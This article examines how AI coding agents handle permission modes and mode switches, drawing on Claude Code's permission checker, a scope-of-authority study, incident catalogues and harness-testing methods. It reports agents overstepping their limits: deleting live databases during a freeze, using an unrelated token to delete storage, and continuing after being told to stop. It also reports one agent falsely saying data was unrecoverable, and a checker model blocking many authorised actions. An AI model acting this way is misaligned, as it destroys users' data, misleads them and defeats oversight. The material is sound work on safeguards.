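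OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, applies this view to the limits of an agent's authority. The agent and the user must share a *scope of autonomy*, which defines the goals the agent may pursue, the side effects it may cause and when it must pause. A product can set that scope. In one example, a coding app has its "auto-apply code" option on, which serves as a permission mode, so the model edits the code directly.

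The agent must stay within its scope until the original user or developer approves a change, even if going beyond it seems to serve the user's best interest. Subagents must keep to the same scope and obey later requests to stop. Every scope also needs a time limit, after which the agent stops until somebody confirms a new scope. A similar time limit on permission modes would contain the damage if a user loosened permissions and forgot about it.

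Within the permitted scope, the Model Spec is closer to the view that an agent should compare consequences. If the user's goals are unclear, the model should minimise the expected irreversible harm from a misunderstanding. For example, when a user asks it to delete old promotional emails, the model suggests archiving them instead. The two views are compatible if explicit permission sets the limits and the agent compares consequences to choose within them.

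The document also covers messages that might change the mode. A later instruction from the user normally replaces an earlier one, but if the agent can't tell whether the user has changed the subject, it should lean towards assuming that the earlier context still applies. By that standard, an agent told to "only plan for now" should keep to planning after an ambiguous remark. Tool results and quoted text carry no authority by default, so an instruction in a project file to edit freely doesn't lift the agent's restrictions.

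None of the August changes to the Model Spec listed in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) concerns the scope of autonomy. The Model Spec sets a target, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that the company's models don't yet fully meet it.

Anthropic's constitution, the document that guides the training of its Claude models, also favours "raising concerns, seeking clarification, or declining to proceed" over acting on assumptions, as quoted in Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice*. Anthropic trains Claude on ambiguous situations and reinforces the choice to pause. It distinguishes gaps the agent can fill by looking something up from questions of preference or intent, which only the user can settle. Auto mode, by contrast, nudges the agent to keep working.

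*Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (Yang, 2026), a design proposal without an experiment, applies the idea of granted authority to modes. In its design, a mode change that reduces the agent's authority may take effect immediately, but one that expands it needs the owner's approval, which the model can't supply itself.

### How Claude Code reads approvals and limits

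The permission checker in Claude Code's Auto mode is similarly lopsided, since it requires approvals to be more specific than prohibitions. According to Anthropic, it applies *hard blocks* first, and nothing the user types can clear them. *Soft blocks* come next and cover destructive actions such as a *force-push*, which overwrites the history of a shared branch. Exceptions in the settings can override a soft block. If none applies, the user can still clear the block with a message that directly describes the exact action.

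| What the user types | What the checker does |
|---|---|
| "Clean up the repo" | Still blocks a force-push |
| "You can force-push" | Still blocks it, because the message doesn't name a branch |
| "Force-push this branch" | Allows that push, but not later ones |
| "Wait until I review before deploying" | Blocks deployments until the user lifts the limit in a later message |
| A request to send secrets to an outside service | Blocks it; the user has to leave Auto mode or run the command themselves |

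How specific the user's approval has to be depends on the danger. If a deletion command contains a variable that the checker can't resolve, the user can clear the block by naming the exact path. If a change would expose secrets when an automated build later runs it, the user has to name what the change will do when it runs, not just approve the push. This makes it harder to approve a harmless-looking step without understanding its result.

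These rules don't settle every case. Suppose the user has typed "wait until I review before deploying" and later types "looks good". The user could mean that the review is finished and the agent may deploy, or only that one file looks fine. The agent can't settle that by its own judgement, so it should ask.

Administrators should also know that a developer's personal exception can override an organisation's soft block, though not its deny rules.

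### When nobody has stated the limit

A permission checker can interpret a message carefully and still make the wrong decision if the message leaves out the relevant rule. Yang, Zhou and colleagues tested this in three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, 2026). They gave each agent 128 tasks that involved cancelling jobs, restarting services, or cleaning up stored files and branches. Each task had a reference list of what the agent was allowed to change, and an action was *out of scope* if it named a target that wasn't on the list.

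The researchers recorded each action the agents submitted for review and the checker's decision. They then had the checkers review the same actions twice more, without running them, once with the original request and once with an added sentence stating the permitted scope. One such sentence allowed the agent to delete only files in the development environment that belonged to a user called alex and to the `auth` component. Finally, the agents repeated all the tasks with the scope stated from the start.

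| | Claude Code | Codex | Qwen Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope actions approved in the original runs | 13 of 24 (54%) | 78 of 84 (93%) | 28 of 35 (80%) |
| Authorised actions blocked in the original runs | 19 of 52 (37%) | 12 of 116 (10%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |
| Out-of-scope actions approved on review, original request | 67% | 92% | 80% |
| The same actions, scope stated | 8% | 20–26% | 20% |
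| Authorised actions blocked on review, original request | 42% | 10% | 29% |
| The same actions, scope stated | 2% | 3% | 2% |
| Tasks with the correct final result, original request | 25% | 34% | 21% |
| Tasks with the correct final result, scope stated | 94% | 99% | 49% |

In the original runs, the checkers weren't significantly more likely to block out-of-scope actions than authorised ones. The percentages can't be used to rank the products, because each checker judged only its own agent's actions and the counts are small.

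Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned. A careful person given the same request could easily have made the same mistakes. The high miss rates don't contradict Anthropic's finding that its checker stopped 89 percent of dangerous commands, because those commands were plainly dangerous and these actions looked ordinary.

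Stronger checkers didn't solve the problem. With a better model from the same company, Codex's checker approved 82 of the 84 out-of-scope actions instead of 77, and Qwen Code's approved 26 of 35 instead of 25. Claude Code's approved one of 24 instead of ten, but only because the stronger model refused to give a verdict whenever a request reached the second stage of the check. Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, the number wrongly blocked rose from 23 to 134.

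More information didn't help by itself either. Yang and colleagues also had nine models judge the actions under a common procedure, and the models approved 58 percent of the out-of-scope ones. With tool results and details such as each target's owner added, they approved 59 percent. Knowing that a colleague owns a file doesn't help a model decide unless it also has a rule about colleagues' files. Stating the scope cut approvals to 9 percent, and adding the extra information then cut them to 1 percent.

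Seeing tool results mattered most for cancelling jobs. A cancellation command may contain only a job number, while the owner's name appears in the result of an earlier lookup. Even with the scope stated, the models approved 60 percent of out-of-scope cancellations when they couldn't see tool results, and 4 percent when they could. Claude Code's checker doesn't receive tool results, so it may be unable to apply a limit the user has stated clearly. A developer can partly make up for this with a script that passes the checker selected facts, such as who owns a job.

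Codex's remaining errors show that a checker can recognise that an action lacks authority and still approve it because it expects little harm. In one round with the scope stated, the checker rated 76 of the 84 actions as poorly authorised. Of these, it blocked all 46 it considered high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 it considered medium-risk. In 15 of those 16 cases, its explanation mentioned that the action was reversible, limited or small.

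Stating the scope helped the agents even more than the checkers. In 384 reruns with the scope stated, no agent proposed an out-of-scope action. With the original requests, the three agents had left out-of-scope changes in 13, 54 and 24 of their 128 tasks each. Qwen Code still left many tasks unfinished, often because it tried to write to its memory files and was refused.

This is strong evidence that a complete statement of scope works, but it shows little about whether users can write one, because Yang and colleagues derived the statements from the reference answers and didn't test partial or mistaken ones. They cite another experiment, *Intent Contracts* (Wang and colleagues, 2026), that clarified only the terms for the environment. In it, 40 to 49 percent of the runs that changed something still acted on the wrong target. The benchmark was also deliberately ambiguous, so everyday requests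 should produce fewer such errors.

### A procedure for unclear modes

The scope study suggests that an agent should get the missing rule from the user before it acts, and the Model Spec suggests what it should do in the meantime. Together they lead to a procedure with five steps:

1. Obey a tightening at once. If the user types "stop editing", the agent makes no further edits, even if the software still allows them.
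2. Treat a loosening as real only if it is explicit and clearly comes from the user or from someone entitled to change the mode.
3. Read the mode from the harness, not from prose in files, tool results or the agent's own earlier messages. If the signals conflict, assume the tighter mode.
4. Continue with work that is easy to undo and that every plausible mode would allow.
5. Ask one specific question, naming the action and its targets.

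The first two steps differ because wrongly loosening restrictions usually does more harm than wrongly tightening them. But a hostile web page could stall an agent with an instruction to stop, so when a request to tighten doesn't come from the user, the agent should ask the user about it instead of halting indefinitely.

The third step requires the model to identify where a message came from. In OpenAI's format, the application labels each message with its source, and the model can't set that label. A harness can therefore announce the mode in a message whose source label can't be faked by text in a file.

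Written instructions can't change the enforced mode. Anthropic notes that Claude Code enforces the permission rules, while instructions only shape what the model tries to do. If a user in Manual mode types "you're in auto now", the agent should point out that the software hasn't switched and explain how to switch modes.

Four of the cases above give the procedure a rough test. It is only a thought experiment, since no agent has run it.

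| Case | What the agent would do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor reports Agent mode after the user has refused it | Assume Plan mode and ask about the contradiction | No unwanted edits |
| "Let's use it", said about a heading | Stay in Plan mode and put the heading in the plan | What the user wanted |
| Old files to delete, some owned by a colleague | List them and ask about the colleague's | Correct, if the agent notices the problem |
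| Cursor sends an order to build the plan while the user is away | Obey, because the order looks like the user's | Dozens of unwanted files |

The first case is the reason for the last part of step 3. An agent that relied only on the harness's latest message would have started editing. The harness is the best source for what the software will allow, but a refusal the user has just given is better evidence of what they authorised.

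The procedure fails in the last case because the model has no reason to doubt the order. Only the harness could have prevented that, for example by labelling the message as its own.

A more common weakness, seen in the case of the colleague's files, is that the procedure starts only when the agent notices a doubt. The scope study suggests a more mechanical trigger. Agents proposed out-of-scope actions in at most 3 percent of requests that named the target, but in 31 to 75 percent of requests where they had to work out the targets from a range of tickets, depending on the product and the wording. So before an action that is hard to undo, an agent could check whether the user named the targets. If the agent inferred them, it should list them and ask, even if it is confident. Some of these questions will be unnecessary, and Yang and colleagues didn't measure how many.

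The wording of the question matters too. "Should I proceed?" encourages the user to say yes. A better question is "Twelve of these files are yours and five are Priya's. Should I delete only yours?", because it includes the missing rule (delete only the user's own files) and lets the user decide whether to apply it.

It also helps if the user answers in a full sentence. Anthropic's list of what Claude Code's checker receives doesn't include the agent's own remarks, so a reply of "yes" may not show the checker what the user agreed to. A reply such as "Delete only my files in dev" gives the agent and the checker the same information.

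### How often to ask

One objection is that so many questions will train people to approve without reading. OpenAI warns in the Model Spec that a scope so narrow that it needs repeated confirmation of trivial actions could teach users to confirm everything. This is a serious concern because Anthropic's testers paid less attention as prompts accumulated.

The objection applies more to frequent questions than to well-placed ones. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, looked for the best moments to ask during a long task. They first watched eight people supervise commercial agents on tasks such as planning trips, filling shopping carts and processing invoices. Seven disliked checking only at the end, but one also said that if every step needed checking, "I'd rather do it myself".

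The participants mostly handled errors by checking the result, looking back through the steps for the mistake, correcting it, and having the agent redo what followed. Zhou and colleagues built a model of this pattern that places checks where they minimise the expected total time.

Suppose a task has 30 one-minute steps and the agent makes a mistake at step 5. If the user checks only at the end, the agent has to redo 26 steps. If the user checks after step 10, it has to redo only six. But each check takes time, so checking after every step can use more time than it saves.

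In the main experiment, 48 people monitored agents and repaired their mistakes, both with intermediate checks placed by the model and with a single check at the end. The intermediate checks cut average completion time by 13.54 percent, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them.

This shows that some interruptions can save time overall, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. The experiment compared intermediate checks with a single check at the end, not with constant prompting. Supervising the agents was also the participants' whole job, so they were probably more alert than someone working on something else. As agents make fewer mistakes, the best interval between checks should also get longer.

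The model also measures only time, on the assumption that the agent can redo a faulty step. That assumption holds for a badly filled spreadsheet but not for a deleted database, where the check has to come before the action even if none is scheduled. An agent can ask immediately before doing anything it can't undo, save smaller doubts for the next planned check, and continue with easily reversed work in the meantime.

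## What incident records show about errors near switches

Cursor users have reported several errors that agents made around mode switches. Someone who sees the mode change and then finds damaged files is likely to blame the mode, so we can't tell from such complaints whether agents make more errors near a switch than at other times. Two catalogues from the autumn of 2026 cover hundreds of incidents of all kinds, but neither consistently records whether a permission mode had just changed.

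### A taxonomy of 695 incidents

In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) searched 3,754 records from two public collections, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database. They looked for the names of 98 agent products, the tag "agentic", and titles containing "agent" or "bot". They checked the 950 candidates against the original news reports and dropped 255 that concerned no real agent, described no actual failure, or involved harm that didn't arise between an agent and the people dealing with it.

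In a random sample of 280 records that the search left out, 23 belonged in the collection, which suggests that the search missed about 230 in all.

Wang and colleagues sorted the remaining 695 incidents into 12 types of failure, and an incident can count under several types. They call these types "failure modes", which are unrelated to permission modes. Low autonomy means a person took part in each of the agent's contributions. High autonomy means the agent took the lead and the person only delegated, approved or observed.

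| Type of failure | Incidents | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| User doesn't know what role the agent has, or that it is an AI | 88 | 63 | 25 |
| User can't tell where information came from | 224 | 184 | 40 |
| User can't see what the agent is doing | 38 | 19 | 19 |
| User can't easily pause or constrain the agent | 81 | 45 | 36 |
| Agent goes beyond what the user delegated | 261 | 170 | 91 |
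| Nobody notices the error in time | 152 | 114 | 38 |
| Error is visible, but too late to stop it | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| Attempt to stop the agent or hand over to a person fails | 42 | 25 | 17 |
| Nobody can repair the damage | 42 | 22 | 20 |
| Agent's behaviour drifts over time | 56 | 43 | 13 |
| Old permissions extend to new activities | 44 | 16 | 28 |
| User becomes dependent on the agent | 54 | 49 | 5 |

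All 12 types occur at both levels. Wang and colleagues conclude that lowering an agent's autonomy changes how it fails but not whether it fails. The counts can't show that autonomy has no effect on whether failures occur, because nobody knows how many sessions at each level went well. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the finding partly reflects their method, since they derived the types from a collection in which about two-thirds of the incidents were low-autonomy. Many of the low-autonomy incidents involved chatbots or voice assistants, which have little in common with a coding agent in Manual mode.

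The category for interventions and handoffs, which has 42 incidents, is the closest to a failed switch. It includes the OpenClaw agent that kept deleting email after its user told it to stop, and an Australian telecoms company's software that kept sending out technicians while staff tried to stop it. But it also includes a companion chatbot that continued unwanted advances after users rejected them, where nobody was changing a permission. The category contains only failed attempts, so it doesn't show how often stopping an agent works.

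Wang and colleagues wanted to code more than two levels of autonomy, but found that incident reports rarely document details such as approval requirements consistently enough to do so. As a result, most switches don't show up in their coding. For example, a session counts as high autonomy whether the user approved a plan or saw only a final summary. Even an agent in Manual mode could arguably count as high, since its user mainly approves what it proposes.

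### The Agent Incident Registry

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and September 2026. Many are security weaknesses that researchers demonstrated without harming anyone. Each record has one autonomy label (assistant, approval-gated copilot, semi-autonomous or fully autonomous), based on the most independent action the agent took during the event.

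A single label can't show that the mode changed. If a user switched from Manual to Auto and the agent then deleted a database, the incident would probably get the same label as one in which the agent had been in Auto all day.

The registry also shows more harm in fully autonomous cases than in approval-gated ones, but much of the gap seems to reflect where the records came from. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI system acted, 8 percent of the 25 approval-gated cases involved real harm, compared with 54 percent of the 59 fully autonomous ones. Researchers' demonstrations and vulnerability reports, which seldom involve real harm, made up 23 of the approval-gated cases but only 26 of the fully autonomous ones. When Kumar and colleagues reweighted the whole catalogue so that each group had the same mix of sources, the share involving real harm was 41 percent for approval-gated cases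 and 45 percent for fully autonomous ones.

Mode errors would mostly be among the 92 records of failures that no attacker triggered. Real harm occurred in 87 of those. The share is probably this high because near misses rarely become public. A user who notices an unwanted switch in time and reverses it has little to report.

Readers also can't tell from the registry what an agent was allowed to do, because the agent's access to tools is unknown in all 487 records. Of these, 390 also lack information on whether safeguards worked. Kumar and colleagues warn against calculating failure rates from the registry, because it has no count of runs without an incident.

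### Did a switch play a part in the well-known cases?

News reports and first-hand accounts give more detail than catalogue entries. The first four cases below caused damage or an outage, and the fifth is a fault a company disclosed in its release notes.

| Case | What happened | Part played by a switch |
|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | The agent deleted a live database during a freeze on changes | The user asked for a tightening, but the software had no mode to enforce it |
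| Google Antigravity, 2025 | The agent deleted a whole drive while clearing one project's cache | None reported; the command was faulty |
| Amazon's Kiro, December 2025 | The agent reportedly deleted and rebuilt a live system | None established; the agent had too much access |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | The agent deleted a live database and its backups | None reported; the agent had too much access |
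| Replit, before April 2026 | Turning on Plan mode during a conversation had no effect | The tightening switch itself failed; no damage reported |

**Replit.** Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with Replit's coding agent and had ordered a freeze on all changes. The agent nevertheless deleted data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, Fortune (2025) reported. It also told him, wrongly, that the data couldn't be restored, but he recovered it himself.

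Lemkin tried to tighten the agent's authority by ordering a freeze in the conversation, but no setting changed. SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* counts eleven warnings in capital letters and says that Replit had no way to enforce a freeze. Replit also had no planning-only mode that Lemkin could have chosen, and the app under development shared one database with the live version. The accounts say the deletion happened during the freeze but don't place it soon after the freeze began, so the case is weak evidence that errors cluster near switches.

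Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by announcing separate development and live databases and a "planning/chat-only mode". SaaStr welcomed the idea of the mode but doubted that it would enforce a freeze. Replit (2025) introduced Plan mode that September. When a user approved a plan by clicking "Start building", the agent switched to Build mode automatically.

Replit's *April 3, 2026* (2026), a list of product changes, disclosed that the software had "silently ignored" users who turned on Plan mode after their first message. A user who had started building and then wanted to pause would presumably still have had an agent that could edit. The public record of this failure is only two sentences long, but it is the clearest switch failure of the five.

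Replit has since dropped the Plan toggle. In its current guide, Replit tells users to ask for a plan in plain language and to say explicitly when they want no changes. Dropping the toggle removes a switch that could fail, but users again depend on the model following a typed instruction, as Lemkin did, so the separate databases are now the more important protection.

**Kiro.** According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to delete and recreate a customer-facing system*, the Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, caused a 13-hour outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud business. Whether the AI is to blame is disputed. Wang and colleagues say Kiro had inherited an engineer's elevated permissions and so avoided the two-person approval normally required for changes to live systems.

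Amazon calls the outage user error and attributes it to a misconfigured role. Whether the user or the agent was at fault, the agent could do more than it should have been able to. Amazon says the outage interrupted one service, which customers use to track their cloud costs, in one of 39 regions. It also says the same could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action, and it has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

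A switch could still have contributed. In PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*, an AWS spokesperson said that Kiro asks for authorisation before any action by default. But in PC Gamer's *Reports claim an AWS outage last year was caused by an AI*, an AWS employee said that engineers had let the agent resolve the issue "without intervention". If both are right, somebody had probably loosened the default, perhaps that day or months earlier. An engineer could also have approved the deletion when Kiro asked.

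**PocketOS** makes software for car rental companies. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, its founder, Crane, describes a Cursor agent working in a test environment. The agent had trouble with a login credential and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send the command, and the deletion took nine seconds.

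Crane's company had created the token to manage web domains and did not know it also allowed the agent to delete live data. Railway did not ask for confirmation, and it stored the backups on the same volume, so they were deleted too. The Verge reports in *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* that the data was eventually recovered, and cautions that some details, including the explanation of why the agent acted, come from the agent's own account.

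Crane prints the exact command but doesn't mention which approval setting Cursor was using, or whether anyone had changed it. If a detailed account by the person affected omits this, a short news story is unlikely to include it.

Wang and colleagues report that Google's Antigravity agent was clearing one project's cache when it ran a command that deleted the user's entire drive. The command bypassed the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed. A sandbox limited to the project folder would have stopped the command, but a clearer mode display would not have corrected it.

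No one has shown that a switch took place shortly before any of the four incidents that involved damage or an outage. This is not evidence that switches are safe, because the accounts contain so little information about modes. But the incidents do suggest that narrower access would have prevented more of this damage than better handling of switches.

### What a measurement needs

To find out whether errors are more common near switches, researchers need to count the actions that went right as well as those that went wrong. In an invented example, a company logs 100,000 tool calls, including 4,000 made in the first ten calls after each of 400 switches. Reviewers find 60 errors, 12 of them in those 4,000 calls.

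| | Just after a switch | At other times | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 4,000 | 96,000 | 100,000 |
| Errors | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| Errors per call | 0.3% | 0.05% | 0.06% |

An error is six times as likely just after a switch, although 80 percent of errors happen at other times. An incident catalogue would list only the errors, so someone reading it would see that most happened at other times and might conclude that switches hardly matter.

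The sixfold ratio can exaggerate how much the company would gain by preventing errors near switches. At the ordinary rate of 0.05 percent, the 4,000 calls would have produced two errors instead of 12. Preventing all ten extra errors would reduce the total only from 60 to 50, though that would still be worthwhile if they were easy to prevent or unusually harmful.

With only 12 errors, the ratio is also uncertain. If the errors are independent, its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 3 to 11. Errors in the same session often share a cause, so the true uncertainty is larger. There are also too few errors to compare switches that loosen approval with switches that tighten it, or switches made by keypress with those made by approving a plan.

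The result also depends on how many calls count as "just after" a switch. If the company counted the first 50 calls after each switch, and the extra calls had the ordinary error rate of 0.05 percent, it would find 20 errors in 20,000 calls, or 0.1 percent. The error rate after a switch would then be twice the ordinary rate instead of six times, even though the agents did nothing different. The researchers should choose the window before they look at the errors, or report results for several windows.

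They also have to decide whether to count blocked actions. A switch from Manual to Auto removes many chances for the user to refuse an edit, so if the agent requests bad edits at a constant rate, more of them will go through after the switch. Counting only completed actions would show the effect of fewer refusals, while counting all requests would show whether the agent had become more error-prone. Both counts are useful, but the two problems call for different remedies.

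### Riskier work can look like an effect of switching

People usually switch modes for a reason, such as leaving Plan mode when the agent is about to edit or moving to Manual when the work reaches a live system. The calls after a switch may therefore be more dangerous than other calls and might have gone wrong just as often without the switch, a problem statisticians call *confounding*.

In the invented example, confounding could account for the entire difference. Suppose every error comes from a call that changes something, and reading files never causes one:

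| | Just after a switch | At other times |
|---|---|---|
| All tool calls | 4,000 | 96,000 |
| Calls that change something | 3,000 | 12,000 |
| Errors | 12 | 48 |
| Errors per call that changes something | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Just after a switch, three-quarters of calls change something, compared with one-eighth at other times. Among calls that change something, the sixfold difference in error rates disappears.

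A fairer comparison would match each call after a switch with similar calls that don't follow one. For edits made just after a switch to Auto, two kinds of match would help:

- **Later edits in the same stretch of Auto mode.** These have the same user, project and enforced mode. But the work may have become easier by then, because the agent has already made the difficult first changes.
- **The first edits in sessions that started in Auto.** These are also the beginning of a piece of work, but no switch came before them. The users and tasks may differ.

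If edits after a switch go wrong more often than both, the switch becomes a more likely cause. Matching still can't correct for unlogged reasons for switching, such as a user's hunch that something is about to go wrong.

Switches that weren't chosen to suit the task avoid much of this problem. When an administrator turns off Auto mode for a whole company, running sessions change mode wherever they happen to be in their work. Researchers could compare what those agents do next with similar sessions at a company where Auto stayed on. This would measure only the effects of switching to more approval, since administrators are unlikely to loosen everyone's sessions mid-task.

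### What a log must record

Wang and colleagues list facts that the two public collections don't record: the agent's level of autonomy, the number of actions since the last human input, whether there was a checkpoint, whether anyone could undo the result, and who was harmed. Measuring errors near switches requires all of these facts and several others.

| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
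| Every tool call, including harmless and blocked ones, with start and end times | Provides the total to divide by, and identifies commands that started before the switch |
| The mode in which the session started | A new default can change the mode without a switch |
| Each switch, with its time, the old and new modes, and the trigger | Separates a keypress from an approved plan or an administrator's policy |
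| The enforced mode, sandbox and permission rules for each call | The same mode can allow different actions under different rules |
| The displayed mode, and every mode notice sent to the model | Shows whether the screen or the model had outdated information |
| Who or what allowed or blocked each call | Separates the agent's mistakes from those of the user or checker |
| The kind of action, its target, and whether it can be undone | Allows researchers to compare similar calls |
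| The number of actions since the user's last input | Shows how long the agent had worked unattended |
| The result, and who was affected | Identifies errors and how serious they were |
| The versions of the harness, model and checker | An update can change the error rate by itself |

Most of this doesn't require the text of the conversation, but reviewers need it for the calls they assess, because whether a deletion was an error depends on what the user asked for. They should judge each call without knowing how close it was to a switch, because otherwise they may look harder for mode errors where they expect them.

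Logs can't automatically record which mode the user believes is on. An immediate stop or undo may mean the user was surprised, but people also undo actions they expected. A product could occasionally hide the mode indicator and ask the user which mode is on. Asking shortly after a switch and again at random times would show how often people are wrong about the mode, even in sessions where nothing goes wrong.

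## How to test an agent's behaviour at switches

A developer can test an agent's behaviour at switches by triggering them on purpose. Learning anything from field logs takes thousands of sessions, and real users suffer the errors first. The harness, the model and the user need separate tests. The harness follows fixed rules, so the developer can check it case by case, using prepared replies in place of a model. A model may respond differently each time, so the developer has to count failures over many runs. Researchers have to ask users what they believe about the mode.

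### The harness as a state machine

A *state machine* describes a system as a set of states and the events that move it from one state to another. For a harness, the state includes the enforced mode, the displayed mode, the last mode notice sent to the model, and the progress of each tool call. The events include keypresses, policy updates, model replies, and decisions from the permission checker.

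The tester then writes down properties that must hold in whatever order the events arrive:

1. No call that changes something starts after a tightening switch unless the new mode allows it.
2. If the user rejects a switch to a looser mode, or doesn't answer, the mode stays the same.
3. Whenever the harness sends the model a request, the latest mode notice in it matches the enforced mode.
4. The display shows the enforced mode before the next call starts.
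5. A deny rule blocks the same calls before and after every switch.

Tests need to cover several properties because a fault can break one and leave the others intact. In April, Cursor switched to Agent mode after the user had refused, and its next message correctly announced Agent mode. A test of the third property would have passed, and only a test of the second would have exposed the fault.

The first property has also failed in a real product. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories about approvals in Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code, describing flaws that the vendors have since fixed. In one, OpenClaw ran a queued action that had been approved before the policy became stricter. Santos-Grueiro also found that two toolkits for building agents, LangChain and the OpenHands SDK, don't recheck the approval policy when they run an approved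 call.

The six modes can't be ranked from loosest to tightest. Switching from Auto to Accept Edits, for example, tightens control over most shell commands but loosens it for `rm`. The tester therefore needs a table of how each mode handles each kind of action.

### Counting the cases

Claude Code has six modes, so there are 30 possible switches between them, counting each direction separately. The direction matters because switching from Auto to Manual can fail in different ways from switching back.

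A switch can happen at four points in a tool call: while the model is still writing its reply, while the call is waiting for a decision, after approval but before the call starts, and while it runs. The call can be one of five kinds: reading a file, editing a file, running a shell command, using a connected service, or starting a subagent. That makes 30 × 4 × 5 = 600 cases.

A table of 30 entries, covering six modes and five kinds of action, saves the developer from working out 600 expected results by hand. Each entry records whether the mode allows the action, asks about it or refuses it. At the first three moments, the new mode's entry gives the expected result. At the fourth, if the developer accepts the rule proposed earlier for running commands, the command should continue and the harness should offer to stop it. The 120 cases that only read a file are worth including because they show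 whether a switch blocks harmless work.

The count of 30 mode changes does not distinguish between causes of a switch. When Auto and Bypass are both available, pressing Shift+Tab once can make only five of those changes, and Soldani notes that Don't Ask never appears in the cycle. The other 25 still need tests because a developer's own program can also change the mode.

### Scripted replies

In a harness test, a small program replaces the model and returns replies that the tester wrote beforehand, so the harness gets the same input every time. A real model might choose a different command on each run, and a failing test could then pass the next time even though nobody had fixed the harness.

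Suppose the tester wants to know what happens if the online shop's user switches from Auto to Manual while the checker is reviewing a server restart:

1. The test starts a session in Auto, and the scripted model asks to restart the test server.
2. A scripted checker receives the call but holds back its verdict.
3. The test switches the session to Manual.
4. The scripted checker approves the call.
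5. The test confirms that the server hasn't restarted, that the user has a prompt to answer, and that the next request to the model announces Manual mode.

Holding back the verdict ensures that the switch happens at the right moment. Waiting a fixed half second before switching would work on some computers but not others.

Joshi tested Crewroom this way. Some tests use a local server that holds each reply until a named event has happened. Others use a fake clock that lets minutes of waiting pass in milliseconds. The main suite makes about 330 scripted runs in roughly four minutes, so running 600 switch cases would be practical.

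Some races still depend on timing that a script can't control. When testing the Stop button, Joshi repeats the riskiest phases thirty times. Thirty repeats have a 96 percent chance of catching a fault that appears in one run out of ten, but only a 26 percent chance of catching one that appears in one run out of a hundred. One of Joshi's own stop tests failed once in ten grouped runs, and Joshi never found the cause.

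A test is also worthless if it can't fail. Joshi plants small mistakes in a copy of the harness, such as changing a retry limit from four to three, and checks that at least one test fails. To check the server restart tests, the tester could delete the line that discards the checker's old verdict. If all 600 cases still pass, they don't test whether the old verdict is discarded.

### What one builder's checklist found

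Joshi's *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* covers 30 decisions a harness builder has to make, from how a turn ends to what an approval request shows. For each, it gives the options, a rule that should hold, the ways the rule tends to break, and a test. The rules contain 83 clauses, of which Joshi labels 56 "tested", 12 "believed" and 15 "open". The "open" label covers both unresolved questions and clauses that Crewroom breaks.

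The test matrix for permission modes combines every kind of rule with every mode, every answer a hook can give, and whether the checker has marked the call as dangerous. If rules and hooks can each allow, ask, deny or be absent, six modes give 4 × 6 × 4 × 2 = 192 combinations. In each one, the strongest refusal must take precedence. The matrix tests one mode at a time, so a switch test would need to start a call in one combination and finish it in another.

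Joshi then turned the 30 decisions into a checklist and applied it to Crewroom, which passed 11 items, failed 14 and wasn't tested on the other five. One of the failed items was the rule that deny rules and other firm refusals come before the mode, the hooks and the checker. The fifth property depends mainly on this rule. For failures that concern permissions, Joshi reports only the verdict, so readers can't tell how Crewroom broke the rule.

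Eight of the 14 failed items had a main clause that Joshi had already labelled "tested". An item fails if any part of it fails, so a passing test of the main rule can still miss a lot.

The self-assessment provides no evidence about switches. Crewroom ran only in the form that handles one request and exits, with nobody there to change the mode. The untested items include approval requests and messages that arrive during work, and a switch affects both. Joshi built the harness, wrote the checklist and scored it alone. Nobody outside the project reviewed the harness, and Joshi hasn't published the test scripts.

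Two of Joshi's experiences are still useful for switch tests. Crewroom's engine can run in two ways, but the default tests covered only one. As a result, 32 recorded baselines and six test files for the other were failing unnoticed. Similarly, a tester who checked Claude Code's Plan mode only in VS Code would miss the terminal sessions in which edits go through. Joshi also found that tests of separate parts passed while the installed application was wrong, in one case because a test expected outdated text. Testing the fourth property therefore requires checking the actual screen.

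### Searching for wrong predictions

A harness can pass every test and still mislead people if it works as its designers intended but not as users expect. Aviation researchers found a way to look for misleading designs before anyone flies them.

Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, starts from a flight in a NASA simulator study. The captain had set the autopilot to climb and to level off at 5,000 feet. Shortly before that altitude, the autopilot switched by itself into the mode that levels the aircraft, and this disarmed the altitude limit. A tenth of a second later the captain adjusted the rate of climb, which put the autopilot back into an ordinary climb with no altitude limit. The captain remarked, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," and the aircraft levelled off about 500 feet too high.

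Rushby wrote two small state machines, one for the autopilot and one for what a pilot might plausibly believe, which is that an armed limit stays armed until the aircraft reaches it. A formula links the two by stating that the pilot should expect the aircraft to level off exactly when the autopilot is armed or already levelling off. A program called Murφ tries the events in every possible order and reports any order that breaks the formula. Computer scientists call this *model checking*, where the "model" is the state machine, not a language model.

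Rushby's rules lead to the captain's mistake in three events:

| Event | Autopilot | Limit armed | Will level off | Pilot expects it to level off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pilot arms the limit | Climbing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The aircraft nears the altitude | Levelling off | No | Yes | Yes |
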